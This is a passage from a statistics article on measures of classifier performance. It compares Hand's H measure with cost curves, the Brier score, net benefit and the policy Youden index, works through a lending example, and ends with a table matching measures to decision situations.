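The R package calculates H using the class proportions in the test set and has no setting for overriding them, which can mislead users in practice. If a researcher tests a fraud detector on a sample with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, the resulting H applies to a population in which half of all payments are fraudulent, while the AUC is unaffected by the proportions.

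Hand and Anagnostopoulos suggest a way to handle proportions that are truly unknown. They give $\pi_1$ its own distribution, by default Beta(2,2), and average over it:

$$H = 1 - \int_0^1 \frac{L(\pi_1)}{L_{\max}(\pi_1)}\; 6\,\pi_1(1 - \pi_1)\, d\pi_1.$$

This default is also a strong assumption. It would suit fraud detection poorly, since nobody expects half of all payments to be fraudulent, but a researcher can replace it with a distribution over plausible rates.

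### H flatters small samples

H assumes the user finds the best threshold for every $c$. The algorithm finds these thresholds on the same cases it uses to measure the loss, so H overstates performance in small samples, as the AUCH does.

The extent of the inflation is easy to see in a tiny sample. Suppose a classifier gives random scores to two cases of class 1 and two of class 0. There are six equally likely orders:

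| Order, from the highest score | AUC | H under Beta(2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.37 |

The average AUC is 0.5, which is correct for a useless classifier, but the average H is 0.37 when it should be 0. The R package would raise the average H to 0.62, because it reverses the scores (with a warning) whenever the AUC is below 0.5. The inflation is small with thousands of cases, but it favours classifiers with jagged ROC curves.

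A researcher can solve this by choosing the thresholds, or recalibrating the scores, on one sample and then measuring the loss at those thresholds on another. This also answers the complaint that H describes an ideal user, since the loss on the second sample reflects the error in choosing thresholds from limited data.

### Cost curves

Flach and colleagues' last objection is that H is a variant of something that already existed, the area under the cost curve, which Drummond and Holte introduced. A cost plot has the skew $z$ on the horizontal axis and the loss

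$$z\,x + (1 - z)(1 - R)$$

on the vertical axis, where $x$ and $R$ are the false and true positive rates at some threshold. Each threshold is a straight line on this plot. It starts at the false negative rate when $z$ = 0 and ends at the false positive rate when $z$ = 1. The cost curve follows the lowest line at each $z$, so it displays the loss of a user who always has the best threshold. A corner of the ROC hull becomes a straight piece of the cost curve, and a straight piece of the hull becomes a corner.

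With equal classes, $z$ equals $c$, so the cost curves of X and Y are the same trapezoid and triangle as before, on the doubled scale. The plot shows that they cross at about 0.476, and how much the lender would lose by choosing the wrong classifier on either side. An ROC plot contains the same information, but the reader has to work out slopes to find it.

The area under the cost curve is the expected loss if every skew is equally likely, and it is 0.160 for X and 0.148 for Y. H replaces skews with cost proportions and the uniform distribution with a Beta. Flach and colleagues see no stronger justification for either change. This is fair as a claim about simplicity, but it doesn't defend the AUC, because the area under the cost curve, like H, uses the same weights for every classifier and ranks Y first.

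A uniform distribution for $z$ may be the better default for rare classes. Since $z = 1/2$ exactly when $c = \pi_1$, half of the weight falls on values of $c$ below $\pi_1$ and half above, which centres the distribution where Hand and Anagnostopoulos wanted theirs to be. Swapping the class labels turns $z$ into $1 - z$ and leaves a uniform distribution unchanged, so the labelling problem doesn't arise. By this measure, the fraud detector removes 58% of a useless classifier's loss whichever class is called class 1.

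### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

Hand reached H by looking for a fault in the AUC. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later learned that Buja, Stuetzle and Shen had derived the same measure in 2005 from the opposite direction, starting with penalties for probability estimates. To see the connection, suppose a classifier gives a case the probability $q$ and the user sets the threshold at $c$. If the case belongs to class 0, the user makes a false positive whenever $c$ is below $q$. If it belongs to class 1, the user makes a false negative whenever $c$ is at least $q$. Averaging the costs over $w$ gives a penalty for each case:

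$$\text{class 0: } \int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad \text{class 1: } \int_q^1 (1 - c)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

If the true probability of class 1 is $\eta$, the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to $q$ is $(q - \eta)\,w(q)$. It is negative when $q$ is below $\eta$ and positive when $q$ is above $\eta$, so the penalty is smallest at $q = \eta$. If $w$ is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, this is the only minimum, so the rule is strictly proper. This is the converse of Buja and colleagues' result that every proper scoring rule is an average of this kind.

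For Beta(2,2), the class 0 penalty is $2q^3 - 1.5q^4$, and the class 1 penalty is the same with $1 - q$ in place of $q$. X scores 80% of its cases on the correct side, with a penalty of 0.0136 each, and 20% on the wrong side, with a penalty of 0.4096 each. The average penalty is 0.0928, the same as the expected minimum loss from the hull.

The two calculations agree because X is calibrated. With miscalibrated scores, the average penalty is higher than the loss computed from the hull, because it includes the extra loss from setting thresholds as if the scores were calibrated. Hand's 2009 algorithm uses the hull. The 2021 notes assume calibrated scores and suggest a simpler estimate, which draws values of $c$ at random and uses each one as the threshold. The two methods give different values of H for a badly calibrated classifier, so a researcher should say which one they used.

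The Brier score, which gives every cost proportion the same weight and assumes that the user sets the threshold at $c$, is the best-known measure of this kind. Baranovski separates the two things it measures. If $p$ is the score and $r$ the true share of class 1 among the cases that receive it, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p - r)^2\big] + \pi_0\pi_1\,(1 - \bar J),$$

where $\bar J$ is the average Youden index over risk thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. The second depends only on how well the scores separate the classes.

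The Brier score's penalty for miscalibration can change a ranking. X has a Brier score of 0.160 and Y has 0.148, so Y ranks higher. If Y reported a 0.85 chance of repayment for its high-scoring group when the true share is 0.704, its Brier score would rise to 0.163 and X would rank higher. This matters to a lender who uses the scores without checking them. A lender who recalibrates them first should still prefer Y if all cost proportions are equally likely, because recalibration removes the penalty.

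The uniform weights may not suit the user either. Baranovski points out that a lender who approves only applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying would judge models mostly on thresholds it never uses. Baranovski says that Zhu and colleagues (2025) address this by weighting the Brier score with a distribution of thresholds.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers often know roughly where the threshold should be, and for them Vickers and Elkin proposed net benefit in 2006. It is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by the odds at the threshold:

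$$\text{net benefit} = \pi_1 R - \frac{c}{1 - c}\,\pi_0\,x.$$

The threshold probability $c$ has the same meaning as the cost proportion. A doctor who treats patients with at least a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, along with the net benefit of treating everyone and that of treating no one (zero).

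Rearranging the formula shows that net benefit is $\pi_1$ minus the ratio of the misclassification loss to $1 - c$. So at any given $c$, the classifier with the higher net benefit has the lower loss. At $c$ = 0.6, X has a net benefit of 0.25 and Y has 0.185. X is as useful to the lender as approving 25 repayers and no defaulters among every 100 applicants. Approving everyone would give a net benefit of −0.25.

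Users can restrict the plot to thresholds they might plausibly use. The experts who disagree about tamoxifen could compare two models of breast cancer risk only at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. If one model did better across that range, they could agree on it without settling their dispute. Reducing the plot to a single number again requires weights for the thresholds, and Baranovski cites Talluri and Shete (2016), who estimate them from doctors' observed decisions. The weights satisfy Hand's requirement if they are the same for every model, but an average of net benefit gives more weight to high thresholds than an average of loss does, because net benefit involves dividing by $1 - c$.

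Decision curves usually apply the threshold directly to the predicted risk, so they include the harm done by miscalibration. That is an advantage when doctors will use the predictions as they are.

### When the policy is already fixed

When the user won't retune the threshold for each classifier, the policy Youden index can compare the classifiers. Baranovski proposed it for comparing two groups under one policy. It is the share of class 1 that the policy acts on minus the share of class 0 that it acts on. For a single threshold, this is the ordinary Youden index. The index evaluates every classifier under the same policy. It doesn't require cost estimates, and the scores don't have to be probabilities.

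Baranovski also defines a version that looks more like an AUC. It considers only pairs that the policy treats differently, such as a repayer it approves and a defaulter it refuses, and reports the share of those pairs that are in the right order. He warns against comparing models by this share. In his example, a lender approves applicants with more than a 70% chance of repaying, and two models score ten applicants, five of whom repay:

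| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 1 | 3 |
| Defaulters approved | 0 | 1 |
| Policy Youden index | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pairs the policy treats differently | 5 | 14 |
| Share of those pairs in the right order | 1 | 0.86 |

The share ranks C above D because C approves one applicant, so its score is computed from five pairs, while D's is computed from fourteen. The share has a flaw similar to the AUC's because its denominator changes with the model. The policy Youden index has no denominator that changes this way, and it ranks D above C.

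It isn't clear that this lender should choose D. The Youden index gives equal weight to the two rates, which with equal classes means treating a bad loan and a lost customer as equally costly. A lender who sets the bar at 70% because of costs has $c$ = 0.7. At that value the loss is 0.12 with C and 0.13 with D, because D's one defaulter costs more than its two extra repayers save. For users who know their costs, Baranovski offers a version that multiplies the false positive rate by a cost ratio $k$, which for this lender is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. C then scores 0.20 and D scores 0.13. The unweighted index suits policies that aren't based on costs, or lenders who regard the two rates as equally important.

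### Choosing a measure

Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, complain that researchers too often pick a measure because others in their field use it. They ranked four classifiers on two data sets by ten measures, and the order changed radically with the measure. They advise starting from what the user will do with the classifier. If the threshold is known, a measure at that threshold is better than an average such as the AUC or H, whose ranking may not match what happens in practice. Averages are for people who must choose a classifier before they know the threshold.

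Reporting several measures does not settle which classifier is better, because one may win on some measures and lose on others. If beating a classifier means winning on most of the measures, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The user still has to decide how much each measure matters.

The table applies this advice to the most common situations and shows which classifier, X or Y, you would choose in each.

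| Situation | Suitable measure | X or Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs known | Minimum loss or net benefit at that $c$, with the threshold chosen on separate data | At $c$ = 0.6, X (loss 0.100 against 0.126) |
| Costs uncertain | H with a cost distribution chosen in advance and reported | Under Beta(4,2), X (0.382 against 0.305); under Beta(2,4), Y (0.529 against 0.382) |
| Costs unknown and ROC curves cross | Cost curves, to find where each classifier is ahead | Y if $c$ is below 0.476, X from there to 0.8, no difference above |
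| Scores taken at face value, any $c$ equally likely | Brier score | Y (0.148 against 0.160) |
| Policy already fixed | Loss under that policy, or the policy Youden index if the two rates matter equally | Approving scores above 0.7 with $c$ = 0.7, X (loss 0.100 against 0.147) |
| Fixed quota | True positive rate within the quota | With 50 loans per 100 applicants, X (40 repayers against about 35) |
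| Ranking only | AUC | X (0.80 against 0.79) |
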